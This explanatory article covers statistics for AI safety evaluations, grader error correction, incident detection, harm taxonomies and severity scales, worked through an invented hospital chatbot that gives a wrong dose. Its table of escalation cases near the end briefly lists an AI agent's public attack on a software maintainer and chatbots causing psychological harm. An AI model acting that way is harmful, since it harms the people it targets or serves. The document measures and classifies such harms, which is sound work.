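Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions about the same medicine, and s̄ is the average score. The sum includes every such pair, counted in both orders. If the chatbot's answers about the same medicine are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the standard error of the 84% score stays at 2.6 points. If the answers about each medicine are always either all safe or all unsafe, the test is only as precise as one with 40 independent questions, and the standard error is 5.8 points.

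Miller compared the two formulas on real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points when the formula allowed for clusters. On MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in different languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. Readers can't predict the size of the adjustment from the number of questions, so Miller recommends publishing the number of clusters as well.

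A buyer who is choosing between this chatbot and the rival that scored 88% needs the standard error of the difference. If the two answered separate sets of 200 questions, it is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 3.5 points. If they answered the same questions, a better formula allows for the fact that both find some questions harder than others:

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two chatbots' scores on individual questions. Suppose both chatbots answered 160 questions safely and both answered 16 unsafely. Only the rival answered another 16 safely, and only the original chatbot answered the remaining 8 safely. Then r is 0.51 and the paired standard error is 2.4 points. The rival's lead is 4 points, plus or minus 4.8, so the two may be equally safe. Miller asks developers to publish r, the difference and its standard error, because readers can't work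 out r from the two overall scores. Item-by-item results would let readers calculate all three.

### Small tests and extreme scores

All these intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. With few questions, the approximation can be poor. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small tests of models whose true scores they knew. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. When small tests contained related questions, even the formula for clusters gave unreliable intervals.

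The approximation fails completely at 0% and 100%. Suppose that after the overdose the firm asks the chatbot 20 questions about blood thinners and finds no dangerous answers. The formula gives √(0 × 1/20) = 0, as if the firm had proved that the chatbot never gives dangerous advice about them. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

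When p is zero, the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which is 3.84/23.84, or 16%. The Bayesian interval has almost the same upper limit. The 20 safe answers are therefore compatible with a chatbot that gives dangerous advice about blood thinners nearly one time in six.

For the model that scored 70% on 198 questions, the Wilson interval runs from 63.3% to 76.0%, so the choice of method hardly matters. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a few hundred questions as a rough minimum for the normal approximation. Even a large benchmark may have too few questions per topic when testers break down its results. FrontierMath, for example, has around 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

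### What the interval is about

In the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should state their assumptions and what they are trying to measure. As NIST's *New Report* explains, they distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider range of similar questions. The simple standard error suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy, where the choice of questions isn't a source of uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

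The hospital cares about generalized accuracy because its patients will ask questions that are not in the test. But the formula is reliable only to the extent that the test questions resemble a random draw from patients' questions. Benchmark designers usually write or select questions deliberately rather than at random, and Miller describes the larger pool of questions as hypothetical.

NIST also demonstrates a method called a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates question difficulty and AI models' ability together. On results from 22 AI models and three benchmarks, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which testers can check.

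The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on logical arguments to judge as valid or invalid. These averages don't show that the models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, or that their performance varied more from one table question to another.

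Agents add further variation. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 29,923 results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. It notes that rankings can change because a model does particularly well on one benchmark, or with a particular scaffold on that benchmark, even if its average performance is the same. Adding tasks to the same benchmark would shrink its error bars but would not show whether the ranking holds on other benchmarks.

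### Deciding which answers count

The calculations so far assume that the firm scored every answer correctly. To check this, readers need to know which observable signs of a dangerous answer the grader looked for. One grader might look for a dose above the recommended maximum, and another for missing advice to see a doctor. Polite wording, such as an opening refusal or warning, is weak evidence that an answer is safe, because the chatbot can still go on to give the wrong dose. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests models' safeguards, human labellers judged the content of the whole response and disregarded surface cues such as disclaimers and refusals.

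The threshold is how strong the evidence must be before an answer counts as showing the behaviour. If a grader rates danger from 1 to 5, counting answers rated 3 or higher gives a rate at least as high as counting only those rated 4 or 5. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous answers but also flags more safe ones.

McCaslin and colleagues say that a report should describe who any human graders were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If a model did the grading, the report should name it, describe the grading process and any changes to the model, and state whether anyone compared its scores with those of people or other automatic graders. As with the chatbot, the grading model's exact version and prompt matter, because changing either could alter the score even if the chatbot's answers stayed the same. Batzner and colleagues' schema has fields for the grading model and its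 prompt.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. When testers revise their scoring rules after seeing early answers, the network asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also warns that testers who use automatic grading may be tempted to measure whatever a machine can score easily. A hospital's testers, for example, might check whether an answer contains the right dose, but not whether a patient could understand it.

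Two rates describe how well a grader matches human labels. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous answers it flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers it passes. Overall agreement with human labels can be misleading. If 5% of answers are dangerous, a grader that passes every answer agrees with the labels 95% of the time but flags none of the dangerous ones.

A grader's high overall accuracy can hide large differences between topics. The grader for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a combination of three automatic evaluators, agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 examples, but it missed 11.4% of the successful attacks on safeguards in cybersecurity and 33% of those in biology. If the true success rate were 10% in both fields, the grader would detect successful attacks in 8.9% of cybersecurity attempts but only 6.7% of biology attempts, and readers might wrongly conclude that the biology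 safeguards were better.

False alarms can distort results even more when the behaviour is rare. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests models with prompts meant to get around their safeguards, reports that its grader judged 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as hazardous. Its designers chose a setting that kept misses low but produced more false alarms. With these error rates, a system that never gave a hazardous response would appear to give one 37.9% of the time. The benchmark's documentation therefore warns against treating its rates as precise. The benchmark compares each system with a fixed reference scored by the same grader, which removes some of the error, but the rest may remain because the grader may make more mistakes on some systems than on others.

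### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Testers who know a grader's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true rate. The method comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for tests that language models grade, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. The observed rate consists of the dangerous answers that the grader catches plus the safe ones that it flags by mistake:

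observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the chatbot has given 10,000 answers, of which 465 are dangerous, a true rate of about 4.7%. Two graders assess all of them.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 96% | 99.5% |
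| Dangerous answers flagged | 418 | 372 |
| Safe answers flagged | 381 | 48 |
| Observed rate | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Calculation | (0.080 + 0.960 − 1) / (0.900 + 0.960 − 1) | (0.042 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.800 + 0.995 − 1) |
| Corrected rate | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Grader A passes 96% of safe answers, but nearly half of its flags are false alarms because safe answers outnumber dangerous ones by about 20 to 1. If the firm had used grader A for this chatbot and grader B for an equally safe rival, the hospital would have thought the rival almost twice as safe.

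The correction assumes, among other things, that the grader's error rates are the same in the actual test as in the calibration sample, a set of answers that people have also labelled. If grader A's specificity were 95% on the chatbot's answers instead of 96%, the corrected rate would be 3.5% instead of 4.7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that such a mismatch can also bias comparisons between models. If testers use one calibration for two models but the grader makes different mistakes on each, the correction can create a difference or conceal one.

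The grader must also be better than guesswork. The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags safe and dangerous answers equally often. The smaller it is, the more the correction magnifies errors in the observed rate. It is 0.86 for grader A but only 0.46 for the MLCommons grader, where a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of about two points in the corrected rate.

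A small calibration sample adds uncertainty. If the firm estimated grader A's specificity from 200 safe answers, the estimate would have a standard error of 1.4 points. This alone would give the corrected rate of 4.7% a standard error of about 1.5 points. The corrected rate is sometimes negative, as it would be if grader A flagged only 3% of the answers. A negative rate could mean that the specificity estimate is too low. A report should therefore give the observed rate, the corrected rate with its interval, and the number of safe and dangerous answers in the calibration sample.

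Finally, the method treats the human labels as correct. The MLCommons documentation acknowledges that trained people also struggle to judge responses to hostile prompts, especially if the response is in code or is a story. When people disagree about what is dangerous, the error rates measure how closely the grader matches one group's judgement.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates random variation from a grader's tendency to favour particular systems. Adding more questions doesn't remove this bias, because if a grader favours one chatbot's style, every extra question repeats it. Using several different graders could reduce the bias. The paper used three runs because a single run can't show how much of the variation is random noise.

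### Finding cases in everyday use

After the hospital group adopts the chatbot, patients choose the questions and nobody labels every answer. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of automatic detection at AI companies. Fast classifiers screen requests and answers as they arrive, and slower ones re-examine the conversations the fast ones flag. Other software periodically reviews stored logs for problems that are hard to see in a single conversation. User complaints, police reports and news stories reveal other cases. The OECD's incident monitor searches news media, so its records depend on what journalists choose to cover.

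These methods find different cases. A classifier built to detect excessive doses would miss a normal dose of the wrong medicine. Patients can complain only if they notice the harm and connect it with the chatbot. News searches will probably find a death or a lawsuit but not a stomach ache. Information may also be spread across organisations. The developer may hold the conversation while the hospital holds the record of the patient's stay, so neither can see the whole incident alone.

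Suppose that in one month a classifier flags 30 of a hospital chatbot's conversations, patients make six complaints and a newspaper reports one case. Reviewers also read 500 randomly chosen conversations and find a dangerous answer in four of them. Only the random review gives a direct estimate of how often the chatbot gives dangerous answers, which is 0.8% of conversations (95% Wilson interval 0.3% to 2.0%). The other three counts can change even if the chatbot stays the same, for example if the hospital lowers the classifier's threshold or makes its complaints form easier to find. An incident record should therefore name the method that found the case and, for an automatic detector, its version and threshold.

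Automatic monitors can miss incidents that people notice. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's internal records to compare incidents in its generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024 with an equal number from its other cloud services. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents and 13.7% of the others, and monitors reported the rest. For generative AI, 11.0% of the monitors' reports were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of people's reports. Excluding false alarms, people reported about 39% of the generative AI incidents.

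Most of these incidents were service failures, which may not have harmed anyone. Among the serious cases that Chen and colleagues studied in detail, 49.8% involved degraded performance, 35.7% failed deployments and 14.5% invalid output, such as poor answers or faulty content filters. Users often had to report the invalid output. One monitor in the study alerted engineers if more than 4% of calls to a service failed within an hour. A monitor like this would not detect a chatbot giving twice the right dose, because the call itself succeeds.

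The gap between AI and other services may partly reflect how new the AI services were. Chen and colleagues found that 45.9% of them were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The AI services had 25.9 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74.4 for other services. The data come from one company and end in early 2024, so today's share could be quite different. The 38.3% is a share of reported incidents, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

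*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes a field for how quickly a failure becomes visible. An immediate failure triggers an alert within minutes, and a delayed one comes to light within hours or days. A silent one emerges only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. One of the paper's examples is Air Canada's chatbot, which told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his journey. The airline had no such policy, but nothing in the system checked the chatbot's answer against the airline's rules.

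Bajaj classified 53% of 36 public incidents as silent. This is weak evidence about AI failures in general, because the sample is small, it comes from sources such as court documents and regulatory filings, and one of the categories is silent by definition. The field would still be useful in individual records, especially with separate dates for when the failure began and when someone found it. If the chatbot started giving wrong doses in March and a new log review found them in June, a record with only the June date could lead investigators to blame a May software update.

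## Classifying harms and describing their severity

After reviewers confirm that the hospital's chatbot gave a patient twice the right dose of a blood thinner, someone has to classify the event. Without agreed categories, one editor might file it under "medical error" and another under "misinformation", and a researcher who searched for only one term would miss some of the cases. A taxonomy is a fixed set of defined categories.

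A record should name the taxonomy its harm labels come from, the edition and the rules the labellers followed. The same word can have different meanings in two taxonomies, or in two editions of one. The labelling rules also affect how much harm is recorded. Under the instructions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, labellers mark discrimination only if there is clear evidence that it occurred. A team that also counted plausible allegations would record more discrimination from the same news stories.

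### Four taxonomies, one overdose

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, such as distress or loss of trust. It also classifies cases by how far the harm materialised. Suppose an AI system wrongly tells a patient to take a double dose of a medicine. If the patient takes it and bleeds, the case is a harm event. If a reviewer finds the wrong answer in the logs and nobody acted on it, the case is a harm issue, meaning that harm could reasonably have occurred. If a pharmacist stops the patient just before the first tablet, the harm issue is also a near-miss, because the danger was imminent.

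CSET counts a case as AI harm only if the harm is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. Its full definition, which includes this requirement, excludes a larger share of incidents in some sectors than in others. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 6 of 15 incidents in education meet the definition, compared with 21 of 28 in transport and storage.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) concerns technical causes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, labellers record what the system was for (such as face recognition), how it worked (such as a transformer neural network) and what went wrong technically (such as bias in the data). They mark each label as "known" or "potential" so that readers can tell findings from guesses. A volunteer who has read only a newspaper article about the overdose could enter "misread table of doses" as a potential failure. If the hospital's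 engineers later confirmed it, the label would change to "known".

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from published frameworks and classifies them using two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused the problem, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy groups risks into seven broad domains, such as misinformation and privacy.

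| Taxonomy | What it classifies | Possible entry for the overdose |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Type of harm, and whether it occurred | Tangible; physical health; harm event |
| GMF | Technical cause | Goal: answering questions (known). Method: language model (known). Failure: misread table of doses (potential) |
| MIT causal | Responsible entity, intent and timing | AI; unintentional; after deployment |
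| MIT domain | Type of risk | Misinformation, or AI system safety, failures and limitations |

The last entry has two answers because the domains overlap. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the repository's developers put each risk in the single most relevant category. Two careful labellers could disagree about which category is most relevant to the overdose, so a database needs a written rule for such cases.

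Researchers also disagree about what the MIT domains measure. Sidhu and colleagues group them with taxonomies of harm. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes them as types of risk and points out that they have no category for physical harm, financial loss or property damage. Mylius's description seems more accurate. "Malicious actors and misuse", for example, describes how harm comes about. The result could be a death or a financial loss, so someone who wants to count deaths needs another taxonomy as well.

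### How a new edition can create a trend

Readers can easily confuse CSET's first and second editions because the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists the fields of the first but opens with a description of the second. The first edition rates a system's autonomy as high, medium or low. The second uses numbered levels, with 1 the most autonomous, so anyone who assumed that 1 meant "low" would reverse the results.

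Changes to a category can do more damage. In the invented series below, a database counts two kinds of case as "misinformation" until 2025, when a new edition moves wrong advice from chatbots into its own category.

| Year | Edition | False news stories | Wrong advice from chatbots | Published count for "misinformation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 2024 | 1 | 42 | 24 | 66 |
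| 2025 | 2 | 44 | 30 | 44 |
| 2026 | 2 | 46 | 36 | 46 |

Both kinds of case rose every year, but the published count fell by a third between 2024 and 2025. A minister who saw only the published count might mistakenly credit a new law with a drop in cases.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label the cases in the AI Incident Database. An earlier edition of its *Harm Taxonomy* had ten types of harm. The current edition has 13, after adding psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation. Some cases that labellers would once have called "toxic or malicious content" may now also appear under one of the new headings, so users need to know which edition a chart uses.

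A trend can also mislead when the categories stay the same. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Severity* page reported that toxic content had become more severe over seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year. In the current edition, "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. If the earlier edition used the same rule, the trend could instead reflect a growing share of incidents that involved toxic content. Suppose that 20 of 100 incidents involved toxic content in one year and 50 of 100 did a few years later, all equally severe. The negligible share would fall from 80% to 50% even though the content was no worse. This could well have happened, since the tracker also reports that systems for generating images, video and voices now account for around half of all incidents.

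The easiest remedy is for a database to add a version field to every label, so that readers can at least see that the 2024 and 2025 figures come from different editions. A mapping table goes further by listing which category in one edition corresponds to which in another. In the invented series, both new categories correspond to the old "misinformation", so an analyst can add them together and get 60, 66, 74 and 82. Hoffmann and Frase intended CSET's framework to allow this kind of mapping between organisations. Each organisation can adapt the framework, and if it documents what it kept, dropped and redefined, others can map its version back to the common core.

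Mapping doesn't work in the other direction, because the 66 old labels from 2024 don't show which cases were false news and which were wrong advice. Someone has to reread the original reports and relabel the cases. Relabelling used to be slow, which Mylius gives as one reason for using a language model. In Mylius's tool, the model first summarises each incident and assigns its categories. In a separate step, it rates the severity of each harm from a structured list of facts, because commentary in the original news reports had led to wrong ratings. The tool also stores a short reason for every decision so that people can check it.

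The record should give the exact version of the labelling model, as it should for a grading model in a test. Mylius's tool used "the latest version of Claude Sonnet", which refers to different models over time. The old labels are also worth keeping because earlier publications relied on them.

Fixed categories would avoid this work but gradually become useless. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

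### What severity consists of

The overdose put one patient in hospital for three days. Now suppose that the chatbot gave the same wrong dose to 39 other patients, who noticed the mistake and ignored it. A single word such as "moderate" would conceal most of this, so a good record separates the components:

| Component | Question | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | How bad was it for each person? | Internal bleeding that needed hospital treatment |
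| Number affected | How many people suffered it? | One |
| Reversibility | Can the victim or system recover? | Full recovery |
| Duration | How long did the harm last? | Three days |
| Actual or potential | Did the harm occur? | Actual for one patient, potential for 39 |

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew up a longer list of eleven dimensions for the OECD from more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. The dimensions include geographic scale and whether the harm was a single event or built up over time.

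The severity of harm is easy to confuse with the number of people harmed. CSET's second edition has a field for the number of people injured, and under its labelling rules, a lost limb and a scraped elbow each count as one injury. The total therefore shows how many people were hurt, but not how badly.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) divides reversibility into containing the problem, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology and restoring society to its earlier state. If the chatbot published patients' medicine lists, engineers could close the leak within an hour, but people who had read the lists would still know what was in them. The paper also argues that severity ratings should take account of who the victim is. For instance, a chatbot that encourages a delusion poses a different danger to someone who already has psychosis.

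Mixing actual with potential harm makes a rating ambiguous. In CSET's first edition, "severe" covered cases in which a small number of people were killed or gravely injured, or almost were. A separate field recorded whether the case was a near miss, but labellers marked this as unclear for 44 of the 100 incidents. For those 44, readers can't tell from the two fields whether an incident rated "severe" had any victims.

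Likelihood should have its own field. Perset and Aranda explain that risk depends on both the probability of an event and how bad it would be. The two change for different reasons. A software update might make fatal answers ten times rarer, but the death of a patient who followed one would be just as bad. A Microsoft worksheet for anticipating harms has separate columns for severity, scale, probability and frequency, followed by an overall rating such as low or high. If a company published only the overall rating, readers might not be able to tell a common nuisance from a rare disaster.

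### The OECD's five levels

Perset and Aranda's definitions produce five levels. The examples are invented.

| Level | Definition, shortened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Could plausibly lead to an incident | A pharmacist stops a dose that would have caused bruising |
| Serious hazard | Could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster | A pharmacist stops a fatal dose |
| Incident | Leads to one of the harms on the OECD's list, such as injury or a violation of rights | A patient takes a wrong dose and bruises badly |
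| Serious incident | Leads to death or to serious harm of one of these kinds | A patient dies |
| Disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope | Thousands of patients bleed at once and the region's hospitals can't treat them all |

The five levels combine two separate scales, one for potential harm (the hazards) and one for actual harm (the other levels). A serious hazard that nearly killed someone therefore can't simply be ranked below an incident that caused a bruise. An analyst who numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and averaged them would treat every near miss as less important than every minor injury.

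Perset and Aranda also left the meaning of "serious" to each jurisdiction, so an event that puts someone in hospital for three days could be an incident in one country and a serious incident in another. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) makes severity a mandatory field in the OECD's reporting form but leaves the numbers of deaths and injuries optional, although those numbers would help readers apply their own threshold. The same paper describes the severity field in the OECD's incident monitor as mostly about physical harm, with values including hazard, injury and death. A data series that combined the monitor's data with completed forms would need a table mapping one set of severity values to the other.

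### Scales for each type of harm

Mylius took ten types of harm from CSET's work and gave each one five levels with measurable criteria where possible. MIT FutureTech, a research group, published a full table of levels based on the work of CSET and Mylius. Four of its ten columns, in shortened form, are:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
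| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None to minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
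| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Over 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state | Global collapse of democracy |

On this scale, the overdose is a level 2 ("minor") physical harm. Level 2 also includes election interference. These labels make sense only alongside their definitions, so a report that gives a label without the table is likely to mislead.

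The levels are also very broad. One death and 99 deaths are both level 3. In the financial column, each middle level covers a hundredfold range, and the smallest level-5 loss is ten million times the largest level-1 loss. The numbers 1 to 5 only rank the harms, so level 4 does not mean a harm is twice as bad as one at level 2. Most columns combine magnitude with the number of people affected, and few mention whether the harm is reversible.

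The severity scale that Saeri and colleagues used in a survey of 272 AI experts has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. In a pilot test, the catastrophic level began at $10 billion. They raised the threshold to $100 billion because estimates already put the annual damage from some risks above $10 billion, but they didn't extend level 4 to meet it. Ratings from before and after the change can't be compared, even though the catastrophic level kept its name and number.

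Some fields have scales for a single sector. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, propose four levels for telecoms and energy networks:

- low, for brief slowdowns;
- moderate, for regional outages or partial loss of service;
- high, for significant disruption;
- critical, for nationwide outages or complete failure.

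A network engineer could apply these levels quickly, but the levels would not help in rating the overdose. Agarwal and Nene compared the basic fields of the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and found that neither set included severity or the version of the AI application.

### Scores from software security

Security teams usually rate flaws in software with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the score for a flaw that affects only the vulnerable component is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

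impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each scored 0.56 if high, 0.22 if low and 0 if there is none. The other four values describe where the attack can come from, how complex it is, what access it requires and whether a user has to take part.

Suppose anyone on the internet can easily make the chatbot reveal other patients' records. The attack affects only confidentiality, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The total, 7.5, counts as "high". If the attack worked only under rare conditions, the complexity value would be 0.44 instead of 0.77 and the score would be 5.9, or "medium". The attack would expose the same records in both cases. CVSS therefore combines the harm with the difficulty of causing it,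 which is closer to likelihood.

That suits a security team deciding which flaw to fix first, but it suits an incident record less well, because how hard the records were to steal no longer matters once they have leaked. CVSS is also of little use in the overdose case, where there was no attacker. Variants for AI, such as the AIVSS project of the security non-profit OWASP, add features of AI agents such as their autonomy and use of tools. These features help predict what a flaw could lead to, but they don't measure what a particular victim suffered.

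In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) present a taxonomy for AI security that has separate records for vulnerabilities and incidents, because one flaw can cause several incidents and one incident can involve several flaws. The taxonomy became the basis for a standard from the European body ETSI. They mention CVSS-style scores only as a possible later addition, but with this structure, a CVSS score could go in the record of the flaw, and each incident could have its own severity rating.

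### Severity in evaluation results

The Princeton researchers argued in their comment to NIST for rating the severity of test failures as well as counting them. Suppose the testing firm does this for the hospital's chatbot and a rival chatbot, giving each 1,000 prompts. It rates each unsafe answer by the worst likely result if a patient followed it.

| Level | Definition | Hospital's chatbot | Rival |
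|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe answer | 950 | 990 |
| 1 | Brief discomfort | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | Needs a doctor | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Needs a stay in hospital | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Permanent injury | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Death | 0 | 10 |
| | Failure rate | 5% | 1% |
| | Mean severity per prompt | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The mean is the same because 50 × 1 and 10 × 5 are both 50. The rival has the better failure rate because it fails a fifth as often. Yet almost anyone would choose the hospital's chatbot, whose failures cause brief discomfort, over one that gives a potentially fatal answer to one prompt in a hundred.

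The mean misleads because it treats one death as equal to five cases of brief discomfort. If a death is w times worse than a case of discomfort, the rival does more harm whenever 10w > 50, or w > 5. With w = 1,000, the totals are 50 and 10,000, so the rival does 200 times as much harm. The testing firm can't determine w by running more tests, because w is a judgement about how much a life matters compared with a stomach ache. If the firm publishes the counts at each severity level, readers can apply their own weights.

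In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts divided 100 points among five severity levels for each of 24 risks, according to how likely they thought each level was over five years. AI systems with dangerous capabilities and competition between developers both had a mean severity of 3.49, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and the second 16.6%. The 95% intervals overlap, so this difference may be due to chance, but it is not visible at all in the means. Saeri and colleagues collected and published distributions because a single level for each risk would have hidden how uncertain the experts were.

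The firm should also give an interval for the most severe level, where the counts are usually small. The 95% Wilson interval for the rival's 10 fatal answers runs from about 5 to 18 per 1,000. For the hospital's chatbot, which gave none, the upper limit is nearly 4 per 1,000.

These severities are all potential, since nobody in the test took the medicine. The firm has to say which possible outcome it rated. A double dose of a blood thinner often causes nothing worse than bruising, but it can cause a fatal bleed in the brain. One grader might rate the usual outcome as level 1 and another the worst outcome as level 5. Both ratings are reasonable, but a reader can't compare them without knowing which outcome each grader used.

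Estimating how likely a harm is in real use requires data beyond the test results. If half the test prompts concerned blood thinners but only one patient in a hundred asks about them, fatal answers could be far more common in the test than in real use. A report should therefore give the number of prompts of each kind, the count at each severity level (including zeros), a definition and example of each level, and the rule for choosing the outcome. If it also gives a single combined score, it needs to state the weights.

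### Testing an escalation rule on ten incidents

Organisations often use severity levels to decide which incidents need urgent attention. Gomez and colleagues tested whether such a rule would catch the right cases. They built a flowchart with eight criteria, chosen from 27 candidates in AI regulation, incident databases and fields such as public health and finance:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
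2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, for example because it was military?
3. Did it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model or the developer's loss of control? If so, escalate at once, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What type of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
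6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Did irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Each incident ends in one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means other countries should receive information or support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. The team worked through ten documented cases and then varied the facts to see what would change the outcome.

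| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hacking with Claude Code | Escalate | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok | Escalate | Severe when assessed as a group |
| Exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss with limited actual harm |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severe when assessed as a group |
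| AI agent's public attack on a software maintainer | Alert | Warning sign below the severity threshold |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Military target selection | Discard | Excluded by existing rules |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to report a violent user, who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the shooting |
| Russian influence campaigns | Escalate | Linked cases that crossed borders, with irreversible effects |
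| Russian disinformation planted in AI training data | Escalate | Linked cases that crossed borders, with irreversible effects |

The deepfakes and the psychological harm showed weaknesses in the severity scale. At the peak, Grok users made about 6,700 sexual images an hour without the subjects' consent. Each image on its own might rate level 2 or 3, so a rule that assessed them one at a time would have missed the episode. Criterion 4 solved this by grouping the images.

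Grouping did not solve the other problem, which was that neither case reached level 4 on the written scale for any single type of harm. The scale did not describe distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity well. Both cases reached level 3 for several types of harm, but the scale had no way to combine them. Gomez and colleagues nevertheless report that both groups met the severity criterion, which requires level 4. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have come from the assessors' view of the total harm, and a team that strictly followed the written levels could have missed both cases.

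The three discarded cases show that a severe outcome isn't enough for escalation. People died in the school shooting, but before anyone rates severity, the flowchart removes any case that AI did not help to cause. This is defensible for a system that tracks harm from AI. But the ricin case would also be lost, even if investigators later found that a chatbot had helped. A record of discarded cases, with the reason for each, would let someone reopen them.

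Psychological harm raises a further difficulty because it has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users with signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figure doesn't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed, since many would have had the same symptoms without it. But if the harm is real, it is continuous and worldwide, so the cross-border criterion is always met and can't signal when to act. Banks set a normal level of fraud losses and react when losses exceed it, and the paper suggests a similar approach to psychological harm. Companies would first have to agree on categories, because OpenAI's figure and Anthropic's measure of "disempowerment potential" cover overlapping but different things.

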